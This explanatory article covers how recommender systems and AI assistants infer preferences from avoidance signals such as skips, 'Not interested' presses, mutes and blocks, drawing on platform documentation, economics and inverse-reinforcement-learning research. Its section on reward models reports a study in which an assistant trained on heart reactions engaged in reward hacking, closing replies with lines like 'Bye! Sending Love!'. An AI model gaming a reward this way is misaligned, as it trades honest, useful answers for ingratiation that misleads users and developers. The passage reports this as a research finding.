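# Inferring preferences from avoidance signals such as blocks, mutes and skips

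## What avoidance signals are and how systems use them

An avoidance signal is a record of a person rejecting or passing over something a computer system has offered, such as by scrolling past a post, skipping a song, muting an account or rejecting a chatbot's answer. Recommender systems, which choose what appears in a social media feed or music stream, collect very large numbers of these signals and use them to estimate what each person wants. Some companies that train AI assistants now do something similar.

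An estimate of someone's preferences can go wrong when their signals conflict. Suppose someone watches a video of a car crash to the end in horror, then presses "Not interested". TikTok (2023) describes watching a longer video from beginning to end as a strong indicator of interest, but it also counts "Not Interested" among the actions that shape later recommendations. This conflict is common enough to matter. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and found that users watched much the same share of a video whether or not they flagged it as unwanted. To test TikTok's controls in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) had some of their automated accounts watch videos before pressing "Not interested".

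Pressing the button is *explicit negative feedback*, an act whose stated function is refusal. Dislikes, mutes, blocks and reports are also explicit. *Implicit negative feedback* is behaviour, such as a skip or a very short view, that a system treats as refusal although the person may not have meant to communicate anything. The distinction is based on the design of the interface and is a poor guide to what people intended. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, and some of them skip videos quickly on purpose to steer their feed.

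### From a missed click to a report

The table lists the main avoidance signals, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Signal | What it acts on | Effort | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| No click | One item | None | The normal outcome |
| Scroll past | One item | A swipe the person would make anyway | Very common |
| Skip | One item that has begun to play | A swipe or tap | Very common |
| Short view | One item | A few seconds, then a swipe | Very common |
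| Dislike | One item | Usually one tap | Rare |
| "Not interested" | One item, often extended to similar ones | A long press or a menu, then a tap | Rare |
| Mute | An account, or a word or hashtag | A menu and a tap, or typing the word | No figure in the datasets below |
| Block | An account | A menu and a tap, plus a possible social cost | No figure in the datasets below |
| Report | An item or account, for breaking rules | Several steps | Rare |

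The boundary between a skip and a short view is a convention. Kaplan and colleagues had their accounts "skip" by watching for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated in June 2026), Instagram's Explore page uses a prediction of whether a person will watch less than three seconds of a video, and one input is how often people skipped the post within two seconds of opening it.

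Explicit refusals take more work, partly because platforms make the controls harder to reach. On TikTok the "Not Interested" button is behind the Share menu or a long press on the video, and Kaplan and colleagues note that some users may not know it exists. X (formerly Twitter) keeps its options to mute, block and report in a menu on each post, and warns that a report "will take a few steps". Blocking has a further drawback, since it ends any following between the two accounts in both directions and on X the blocked person can discover it by visiting the blocker's profile, whereas a mute stays invisible.

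Explicit avoidance signals such as dislikes are rare, and their rates seem to vary between products. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of logs from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network. The logs hold 40.8 billion exposures (occasions on which a person saw a video), 1.17 billion likes and 11.9 million dislikes. That is one dislike for about every 3,400 exposures, and 99 likes for every dislike. The music-streaming logs in *Yambda-5B* (2025), from Yandex.Music, contain one dislike for about every 400 listens, and fewer than eight likes for every dislike. The gap is only indicative, because a listen and a video exposure are different units, but it is a reason not to assume that one product's rate applies to another.

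A few users also do most of the flagging. About 29% of the Kuaishou users in De Toni and colleagues' data flagged anything during the month, with either "Do not recommend" or "Report", so the platform had no such flags to learn from for the rest. Among the users who did flag something, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand, and more than 95% flagged fewer than one in a hundred.

Implicit signals provide the missing data. In the same Kuaishou group, 21% of views had no watch time. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* that skips on a short-video platform were nearly as numerous as views of adequate length. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Beyond Positive Signals* that positive behaviour made up 7.4%, 37.9% and 6.3% of the records in the three datasets they used, so most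 records in each were not positive.

The meaning of these signals is much less clear. Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *GISTBench* that a skip may reflect momentary disinterest, fatigue with a run of similar content, or a video that doesn't suit the moment. A person who skips several cooking videos may still like cooking, particularly if they clearly enjoy other cooking videos.

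The table orders signals by effort and explicitness, not by certainty, and a strong signal can still reveal only a narrow preference. X recommends muting as a way to stay connected with friends without reading all their posts, so a mute may reflect how often a friend posts rather than anything about the friendship. A report is primarily a complaint to moderators, but Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* also treats it as a preference and tries to show the person less content like the reported post. People also change their minds. The Yandex.Music logs include 2.4 million withdrawn dislikes, about one for every five dislikes.

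### How a recommender chooses

A large platform has a fraction of a second to pick a handful of items from billions, so it cannot examine each one carefully. It first uses *retrieval* to pick candidates from the whole catalogue, quickly and crudely, and then *ranking* to order them with slower, more accurate models. In Instagram's Explore, retrieval produces up to 1,500 posts, a light ranking model cuts these to 100, and a heavier model orders those.

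Meta (2023) describes a common method of retrieval, the "two-tower" model, which consists of two neural networks. One turns data about a person into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for each item. Training adjusts both networks so that a person's embedding lies close to those of items the person is likely to engage with, for instance by liking them. (*Engagement* here means any measured activity on an item, including viewing time.) To find candidates, the system looks up the items whose embeddings are closest to the person's. It can also start from posts the person has liked, saved or shared and fetch similar ones.

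The heavy ranking model doesn't predict whether a person will "like" an item in the ordinary sense of the word. It predicts a set of separate actions, each with its own probability: that the person will click, press the like button, save the post, watch more than 95% of the video, leave within three seconds, press "Not interested". A formula then combines the probabilities into one score. Meta gives this version, in which each *W* is a weight that engineers choose and tune:

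$$\text{score} = W_{\text{click}} P(\text{click}) + W_{\text{like}} P(\text{like}) - W_{\text{see less}} P(\text{see less}) + \dots$$

Suppose post A has a 30% chance of a click, a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a "see less". Post B has a 35% chance of a click, the same chance of a like and a 1% chance of a "see less". With weights of 1 for a click, 4 for a like and −5 for a "see less", A scores 0.495 and B scores 0.500, so B ranks first even though it is ten times as likely to get a "see less". Changing the last weight to −10 reverses the order, with A at 0.49 and B at 0.45. Explicit refusals are so rare that their predicted probabilities are usually tiny, so a modest weight gives them almost no influence on the feed.

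Retrieval also limits ranking, which can reorder only the candidates that retrieval supplies. If a user watches a few car-crash videos in horror and retrieval learns to supply more of them, a ranking penalty can push them down, but the pool will already contain many.

### Four uses of an avoidance signal

The simplest way to use an avoidance signal is as a *hard filter*, a rule that removes items before any model scores them. According to the description X published with the code it released in May 2026, its For You system drops posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted, and posts containing the reader's muted keywords, before it predicts anything. This kind of filter doesn't need to infer what the person likes, because the person has named the account or word to remove. Filtering is less definite when a platform promises to filter "similar" content, as Instagram does after a user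 presses "Not interested", because a model then has to decide what counts as similar.

An avoidance signal can also serve as an *input feature*, a piece of information that a model uses to make a prediction. On Instagram, the number of posts on which someone has recently pressed "Not interested" helps predict whether they will press it again. Cheng and colleagues give their model a single chronological history of the items a person skipped and the items they engaged with. A feature has no fixed meaning, because training determines whether a past skip of one football clip raises or lowers the predicted interest in the next one, and the effect can differ from person to person.

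Using behaviour as a *training label* is a stronger commitment, because the model learns to reproduce the label. Whoever creates the labels has to decide in advance what the behaviour means. For short videos, *Inverse Learning with Extremely Sparse Feedback for Recommendation* (2023) counts a view of more than 80% of a video's length as positive feedback and a view of less than 20% as negative. Under that rule the car crash video becomes a positive example, because the rule doesn't account for why the viewer watched. A model that fits these labels perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

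The last of these is the *negative term in the ranking score*, the part of Meta's formula with the minus sign. X's model predicts the probability that a reader will press "not interested" on a post, mute or block its author, or report it, and the score gives these actions negative weights. The model makes these predictions before the reader has refused the post, based on how that reader and others have behaved in the past, so one reader's refusals can lower the rank of a post in a stranger's feed.

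A single act may pass through several of these channels. A block on X always removes the blocked author from the blocker's feed. A model that predicts other blocks must also learn from events like this one, but the influence of a single block on those predictions is diffuse and hard for the blocker to see. Claims that a platform "respects" blocks or "uses" dislikes are therefore ambiguous, since the same words can describe a guarantee or a slight change in a probability.

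### Reward models

A recommender selects from existing items, whereas an AI assistant writes new answers, and training on user behaviour can change what it writes. Developers usually do this training with a *reward model*, a learned function that scores the assistant's answers. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Developers have mostly built reward models from the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) object that these annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users, whose behaviour is also available on a far larger scale. They trained a reward model on heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's messages, labelling messages with a heart 1 and those without a heart 0. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the team raised the share of messages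 with hearts to 10% of the million training examples.

The label 0 treats the table's "no click" as a rejection, although most people who leave no heart have just read the answer and moved on. Han and colleagues found that, as a result, the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals of improper requests, because users seldom give a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Hard optimisation also led to *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. The assistant began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" For similar reasons, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) treats models of thumbs-up clicks and continued chats as unsuitable direct training targets, and instead uses them as additional scores for choosing among candidate answers.

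### False interest and false dislike

A system that infers preferences from behaviour can make two kinds of error. It can infer an interest the person does not have (a *false interest*) or a dislike the person does not have (a *false dislike*).

The car crash video can lead to either a false interest or a false dislike. If the system gives more weight to the full viewing, it recommends more crashes to someone who doesn't want them. If it gives more weight to the press of "Not interested" and applies it too broadly, motor racing may disappear from the feed of someone who loves it. A false dislike can also arise from a video that isn't upsetting. According to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, a person who presses "Not interested" can then choose between the reasons "I've already watched the video" and "I don't like the video". These reasons have nearly opposite implications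 for what to recommend next, but the follow-up question is optional. If someone presses the button because they have already seen and enjoyed a video, then skips the question, the system may wrongly infer that they disliked it.

Skips carry the same risk on a larger scale. Pan and colleagues compared skipped videos with videos the same people watched properly around the same time, and found that the two often shared a category, even at the finest level of classification. They infer that people were rejecting a particular feature of the video or had seen enough of that kind for the moment. A system that treats such a skip as dislike of the whole category goes well beyond the evidence.

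A behaviour log alone is not enough to detect either error, because it records what users did but not why. The most direct way to get other evidence is to ask them. YouTube lists satisfaction surveys among its main signals, along with watch history and dislikes, so that its system can measure satisfaction as well as watch time.

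## What a refusal can reveal, in theory

Economists tried to infer what people want from what they do long before recommender systems existed. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand from choices alone, without "utility", the satisfaction people supposedly get from goods, which nobody knew how to measure. If a shopper buys apples when pears are just as affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for apples, and a consistent shopper will not buy pears on another day when apples are still affordable. A preference inferred in this way is called a *revealed preference*. The *choice set* is the set of options a person actually had and knew of.

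*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how later economists built on this idea. Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stricter consistency condition on choices has the same implications for demand as the utility theory Samuelson wanted to replace. Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices in situations they have not observed, much as a recommender uses a log of past views to rank new videos.

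Some economists go further and hold that a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that people's choices can differ from their preferences. For example, someone who dreads a colleague's holiday photos may leave the account unmuted out of politeness, so the log records no refusal even though they would rather not see the photos. In *Rational fools*, Sen later criticised "definitional egoism", the assumption that people always maximise their own utility, so that their choices can be faulted only for inconsistency. Under that assumption, a person who watches distressing videos every night is getting what they want.

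A choice also depends on what the person believes. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later choices badly. Skips can mislead in the same way, because a listener who skips a song after two seconds is rejecting what they expected to hear.

Choices can also depend on circumstances. Beck discusses a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. Her tastes haven't changed, but to find a consistent preference in her choices, an observer has to describe the options more finely, as "tea before an important meeting" and "coffee on a relaxed day". A music service could likewise treat a song at work and the same song at the gym as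 different items, but it would then have fewer skips to learn from for each one.

### A formula for interpreting an act

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method for robots that learn from people. They treat any human act, including pushing a robot away or switching it off, as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody ever listed the options. The probability that a person chooses option *c* is

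$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *r* is the reward function, which gives a number for how much the person values each possible course of events. This is what the system is trying to learn.
- *ξ* is one course of events, which roboticists call a trajectory.
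- *C* is the choice set, and *c′* stands for each option in it in turn.
- *ψ* is the "grounding function", which links an option to the courses of events it may bring about.
- 𝔼 is the expected value, here the average reward over those courses of events, weighted by how likely each one is.
- *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always choose the best.

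The denominator adds up the same quantity for every option, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose people accept options that are good enough but fall short of the best one by some fixed amount on average. Jeon and colleagues show that, of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the exponential one adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller *β*. This is a reason to use the exponential form when little else is known, but it isn't evidence that people skip songs this way. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the same form.

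In the formula, a listener chooses between letting a song play, which leads to the rest of it, and skipping to whatever comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *β* is 1 and the rest of the song is worth 1 to the listener. If they expect the next song to be worth 0, the probability of a skip is 27%. If they expect it to be worth 2, the probability is 73%, even though they like the current song just as much. A skip is therefore evidence of how much the listener values a song relative to what they expect instead, so a system that ignores the rest of the queue will overestimate how much they dislike the songs they skip in a good playlist.

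A block applies to everything an account would post in future. The closest case in Jeon and colleagues' paper is the off switch, where the person chooses between letting the robot carry on with its plan and having it stand still. If the person switches it off, the robot can infer that they preferred standing still to the whole of the remaining plan. Someone who blocks an account similarly compares a future with that account in it to one without. Suppose that a person expects 50 more posts from an account, each worth 0.1 to them, and one abusive message worth −20. Leaving the account alone is then worth −15. If the effort and awkwardness of blocking are worth −2, the person will almost certainly block the account, even though they enjoy its posts. A system that treated the block as a dislike of the account's subject matter would be wrong.

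Most platforms offer several ways to refuse, and a person's choice among them is also informative. Jeon and colleagues call this the "meta-choice". In their experiment, a simulated person could either correct a robot's route or switch the robot off, and the robot learned more when it took account of the option the person had passed up. If every possible correction led through lava, switching off was the sensible choice, and the robot could be more confident that lava was bad. By the same logic, a block is more informative when the person could have muted the account instead. But the method did badly when the simulated person picked between the two kinds of feedback at random, and Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the meta-choice when people make it poorly. Many users may choose poorly, since some never find the controls.

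### How much to learn from one skip

The formula gives the probability of an act for someone with known preferences. A recommender has to infer the preferences from the act, which it can do with Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The recommender starts with the odds, before the act, that the person likes the song and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the act if the person likes the song divided by its probability if they don't.

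All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a service starts with a 0.7 probability that a user likes a song, which is odds of 7 to 3. People skip a song they like 30% of the time and a song they dislike 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a skip is 3/7:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = 1$$

One skip lowers the probability that the user likes the song to 0.5. That is a large drop from the service's fairly high initial estimate, but dislike is still no more likely than liking. If the song plays to the end instead, the probability rises to 0.84.

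A second skip, if it is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 3/7 again and lowers the probability that the user likes the song to 0.3. *Independent* here means that, once we know whether the user likes the song, knowing about the first skip doesn't help us predict the second. Jeon and colleagues make this assumption when they multiply probabilities to combine several acts, and they warn that it fails when people can choose among types of feedback. It also fails when the skips share a cause, as when a user with a headache skips a favourite song twice in ten minutes.

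Suppose that, because moods last, the user has an 80% chance of repeating whatever they did last time and a 20% chance of deciding afresh. The second skip then lowers the probability of liking only from 0.50 to 0.48. The gap between the two calculations grows with every skip. After five skips in one evening, a service that treats them as independent puts the probability that the user likes the song at 3%, while a service that allows for the mood puts it at 41%. Much of the false dislike that a system infers from skips could come from treating them as independent, and a larger log doesn't fix this if the extra skips come from the same few evenings.

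A dislike button works differently. Suppose users press it on 0.1% of the songs they like, perhaps by accident, and on 2% of the songs they dislike. A press is 20 times as likely for a disliked song, so it lowers the probability that the user likes the song from 0.7 to 0.10. Not pressing the button raises that probability only from 0.700 to 0.704, because nearly everyone leaves it alone whatever they think of the song. A system that counts every unpressed button as mild approval is therefore adding up very weak evidence. It would take about 156 independent plays without a press to cancel out a single press.

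The strength of a press as evidence depends heavily on how rarely people press the button for songs they like. If they pressed it for 1% of those songs instead of 0.1%, a press would lower the probability that they like a song only to 0.54. People could easily press a button that often for things they like if they also use it to mean "I've already watched this", so a signal isn't reliable just because it is rare.

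### When the system has the options wrong

These calculations assume that the system knows what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, not noticing that the shop also stocks a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

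To find out how much such errors matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across small grids that contained a goal and patches of lava. The simulated person picked the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it had come from another. The robot then chose its own route using the preferences it had inferred. They measured harm as *regret*, which is how much worse the robot's route was, by the person's true preferences, than the one it would have chosen had it known the person's real options.

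The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong choice set often did no damage. Mean regret was about 0.2 when the robot's set included all of the person's real options plus a better route that the person did not have. It was about 2.1, with a worst case of 24.7, when the set included such a route but also left out some of the real options. In that second case, the person's pick can be the worst route in the robot's set. In one example, a person with two terrible routes took the slightly better one, and the robot inferred that they wanted to walk a long way through lava.

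Something similar can happen on a feed. If a user can choose only between two grim news videos and watches the milder one, a system that assumes they also turned down a hundred cheerful videos will infer that they like grim news. The same error can occur with refusals. Suppose a user wants fewer posts from a friend, doesn't know that muting exists, and blocks the friend. A system that assumes the user knew about both controls will infer that they preferred a complete break, when they would have chosen to mute.

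Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, since this makes the most harmful type of error less likely. That is sensible advice against the worst case, but it does not help in the peanut example, where the robot went wrong because it assumed too large a set. The researchers also drew most of their choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the one test with a realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so overlooked a route that avoided the lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected that route, and it learned badly as a result.

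Recommenders sometimes treat an unclicked item as a rejected one, which is valid only if the user saw it. The user may not have scrolled far enough to see it, so some researchers build exposure models to estimate what each person saw.

### Preferences and mistakes

Even a system that knew every option could not work out a person's preferences from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting behaviour into two unknown parts. One is the reward function, *R*, and the other is the "planner", *p*, which stands for everything that turns what a person wants into what they do, including biases and errors. An observer sees only the result, the person's policy *π*:

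$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Take someone who scrolls past every gardening video. They may dislike gardening and act sensibly on that dislike. They may love gardening and have a planner that always does the opposite of what they want. Or they may have no preferences, and a planner that scrolls past gardening regardless. Each explanation fits the record perfectly. More data would not separate them, because the problem remains even for the observer Armstrong and Mindermann assume, who already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

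Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the backwards gardener, however absurd it seems. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function adds very little to the program, so "wants gardening and always acts against it" is about as simple as "dislikes gardening and acts on it". The explanations that people would find reasonable are probably more complex than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of human error has to describe many particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they argue for this last claim but do not prove it.

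People still judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which they call "normative assumptions", and they hope that a few modest ones would be enough. For a recommender, one such assumption might be that people who press "Not interested" usually want less of what they pressed it on. Surveys can help because it is much easier to accept that people mostly answer honestly than that they enjoy whatever they watch to the end. The theorem still applies to survey answers, since they are also behaviour and a sufficiently perverse person might answer every question backwards.

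A milder version of the theorem's problem also affects the choice formula. The formula allows for mistakes only as random noise, which tends to average out, but many human mistakes are systematic. If someone means to stop watching at eleven but continues until two every night, each repetition of the mistake adds to the apparent evidence that they wanted to keep watching. As Armstrong and Mindermann put it, failing to achieve an achievable goal does not imply that the person wanted to fail. Some researchers deal with this by modelling users whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences.

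### Learning prohibitions from what people avoid

People avoid some things because they enjoy them less, and others because they have ruled them out. A recommender needs to distinguish the two, because an item's other qualities can make up for a mild dislike but should not override a prohibition. For example, a parent who never plays horror films while a child is in the room does not want one recommended then, however good it is.

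*Constraint inference* is a method for learning prohibitions from behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward function, such as a preference for short routes, and with a set of demonstrations. They then look for the prohibitions that would best explain why people didn't take the routes that the reward function predicts. If *K* is a set of prohibitions, the probability of an allowed route *ξ* is

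$$P(\xi \mid K) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } K} e^{R(\xi')}}$$

and the probability of a forbidden route is zero. Forbidding a route that nobody took removes a term from the denominator, and this makes the routes people did take more probable. The best candidate is the prohibition that removes the most expected traffic without ruling out any route that someone actually took.

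Avoidance is informative only where the system had good reason to expect the opposite. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of people would normally walk through the middle of a room. If 20 people cross and all of them avoid the middle, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 27,000, so something is probably in the way. If only three people cross, the probability is 22%, and the detour is weak evidence. If just 1% of people would normally go through a certain corner, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 will, so its emptiness is almost no evidence of an obstacle. In Scobee and Sastry's simulation, the method failed to detect a real ban on one diagonal move because people heading for the goal would hardly ever have made that move anyway.

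The method tends to infer prohibitions that don't exist, because banning everything that nobody did always fits the data best. To avoid banning everything, Scobee and Sastry add prohibitions one at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. False prohibitions are more common when the threshold is low or there are few demonstrations. In their test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, the method correctly found an obstacle in the middle but also marked three empty places as forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later version that includes an explicit penalty for each extra prohibition.

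A recommender would face a harder problem than the robot, because nobody can give it the user's reward function. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and prohibitions can explain the same behaviour, and that methods of this kind generally avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the rewards are known. If a system wrongly assumes that someone loves horror films and finds none in the log, it will infer a ban that doesn't exist. Scobee and Sastry's method can also miss a real rule, because it never forbids anything that appears in a demonstration. If the parent watched one horror film alone at midnight, the method would not learn the rule.

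It is much safer to let people state their prohibitions, as they do with a block or a muted keyword.

### Acts and messages

Skipping a song starts the next one even if the system doesn't learn from it, but pressing "Not interested" on a video has little point unless the system responds. Someone who only wanted to get away from the video could have swiped with less effort, so the press is best understood as a message to the system. One act can serve both purposes, as when someone skips a video to escape it and to steer their feed.

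Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when a robot confuses *literal* people, who simply pursue their own goals, with *pedagogic* people, who act so as to teach the robot what their goals are. Suppose a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either path, whereas a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Now suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it should raise the probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it should be certain that grass is forbidden.

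Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as a robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. A robot that assumes literal behaviour is, by definition, the best partner for a literal person. If that person starts to teach the robot, the result can only improve, because teaching is defined that way. A robot that assumes it is being taught has no such guarantee when the person is literal.

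The literal robot's advantage was even clearer with real people. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 online participants who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour either was safe or lost them points. Some participants just played for points, while others knew that a learner would see their moves. Even with the participants who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the participants in the teaching group. But in Milli and Dragan's simulation, this mix of people lowered the teaching robot's accuracy by only about ten percentage points, which should still have left it ahead. People evidently also departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

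Milli and Dragan also show that a model which predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring what they want. This is a problem for recommenders because engineers can check a prediction of the next skip against the log within seconds, but the log doesn't contain the preference behind the skip.

A system should interpret skips literally by default. Most people who skip a song just want a different song, and a system that treats every skip as a message about the user's tastes will infer many false dislikes. A literal reading will miss some of what strategic skippers are trying to tell the system, but the theorem suggests that this is the less harmful mistake. The theorem is less useful for "Not interested", since pressing it makes little sense except as a message. The harder question there is what the system should do with that message.

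One approach is to treat the press as one strong piece of evidence and combine it with the rest. With the invented numbers from the music example, a press divides the odds that the user likes something by 20, and each full play multiplies them by 7/3, so four full plays outweigh the press. This is a bad result for the person who watches car crashes in horror, because the views they pressed the button to correct are the ones that outweigh it.

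The alternative is to obey. A user who presses "Not interested" has told the system what to do, and they have some authority over their own feed even if a model infers different tastes. Obedience is also easier to understand. People can learn what a button does if it does the same thing every time, and Milli and Dragan suggest that simple robots may work better if they are easier for people to teach. If presses only feed into a weighted average and have no visible effect, users have little reason to keep pressing, and the system loses its clearest source of information about what they don't want. Obeying by mistake also usually does little harm, because a large catalogue has plenty of other videos.

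The argument against simply obeying a user's messages is that they also need interpretation. People press the wrong button, lend their phones to their children and change their minds. "Not interested" does not specify whether the problem is the video, its maker or the whole subject. Jeon and colleagues treat even an objective written for a robot as only evidence of what the person wants, since it may fail in situations they didn't foresee. They suggest interpreting an instruction by considering what else the person could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still forever, but a person who wanted that would have asked for it. Similarly, if a menu offers both "Not interested" and a way to remove a whole channel, someone who presses the first has probably not asked for the second.

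These objections are mostly about how far a refusal extends, so they are weak where the user has specified its extent. Even if a model predicts that someone would enjoy an account they have blocked, the objections don't justify showing it to them. The best policy is probably to obey a refusal within its plain meaning, let the user undo it, and treat it as ordinary evidence about everything else. For the viewer of the car crash, the platform would remove that video and others very like it, however long they had watched, and would change its motor racing recommendations only slightly.

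## Items never shown, and why false dislikes persist

Skips, mutes and blocks are actions, but most negative examples in recommender training are items the person never acted on, often because they never saw them. A service that treats this inaction as dislike can create a very large number of false dislikes. It may then stop showing those items and so lose the chance to correct its mistake.

### Absence as weak evidence

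Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, developed a method of learning from absences that researchers still use as a baseline. Their data covered four weeks of viewing on about 300,000 television set-top boxes, during which about 17,000 programmes aired. Of the 5.1 billion possible pairs of a box and a programme, only 32 million (0.6%) showed any viewing.

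Hu and colleagues couldn't drop the 99.4% of viewer-programme pairs with no recorded viewing. A model trained only on programmes people watched would have only positive examples, and could fit them by predicting that everyone likes everything. They also expected most dislikes to be among the unwatched programmes. But someone might miss a programme because they disliked it, had never heard of it, were out, or were watching something else. The method therefore treats every unwatched programme as a negative example but gives each one little weight.

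It starts with $r_{ui}$, the number of times user *u* watched programme *i*. This is 0.7 for someone who watched 70% of it and 2 for someone who watched it twice. The method turns this number into a yes-or-no preference:

$$p_{ui} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{ui} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_{ui} = 0 \end{cases}$$

It then attaches a confidence to that preference:

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

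Hu and colleagues found that an *α* of 40 worked well. An unwatched programme then has a confidence of 1, and one watched once in full has a confidence of 41. More viewing raises the confidence that the person likes the programme, but it doesn't mean they like it more, since people may watch their favourite film once and a fairly good series every week.

Finally, the model learns an embedding for each user, $x_u$, and for each programme, $y_i$. It predicts the preference by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results, which is written $x_u^\top y_i$. Training looks for the numbers that minimise

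$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\left(p_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \lVert x_u \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i \rVert^2\right)$$

The first part adds up the squared errors, each multiplied by its confidence. The second part penalises large numbers, which makes the model less likely to memorise the data. An error of 0.5 adds 10.25 to the total for a fully watched programme but only 0.25 for an unwatched one. If similar viewers liked an unwatched programme, the model can therefore give it a high score without adding much to the total, and it recommends these high-scoring programmes.

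To test the method, Hu and colleagues ranked all the programmes for each user and checked the positions of those the user watched for the first time the following week. They used a logarithmic version of the confidence formula because some recorders had captured the same programme hundreds of times. With 100 numbers in each embedding, the average position was 8.6% of the way down the list. It was 10.5% when every user-programme pair had the same confidence, and 16.5% when the system just recommended popular programmes. The confidence weights therefore helped to predict viewing. But Hu and colleagues had no record of which programmes people disliked, so they could not check whether the low scores were right.

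Giving every absence the same weight is also crude, because absences are individually weak evidence but together can outweigh everything the person did. The average box had about 107 watched programmes and 16,900 unwatched ones. If someone had watched each of the 107 once in full, the simple formula would give those programmes a total confidence of about 4,400, against 16,900 for the absences. Hu and colleagues suggested varying the confidence, for instance by giving an absence less weight if a favourite show was on at the same time.

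### Random negatives

Many systems avoid processing every absence by using *negative sampling*. For each item a person consumed, the system draws one or more items at random from those they didn't, and trains the model to score the consumed item higher. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009), in *BPR*, introduced a widely used version. If $\hat{x}_{ui}$ is the model's score for user *u* and item *i*, the probability that the user prefers *i* to *j* is

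$$P(i >_u j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj})}}$$

Training uses randomly drawn pairs of a consumed item and an unconsumed one, and raises the modelled probability that the person prefers the consumed item. Rendle and colleagues chose pairs because, if every unconsumed item were labelled 0, a model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly would score them all 0 and couldn't rank them, which is what the system must later do. Pairs avoid that problem, but they still assume that a person prefers everything they have consumed to everything they haven't, which is false for anyone who would prefer a band they haven't heard yet.

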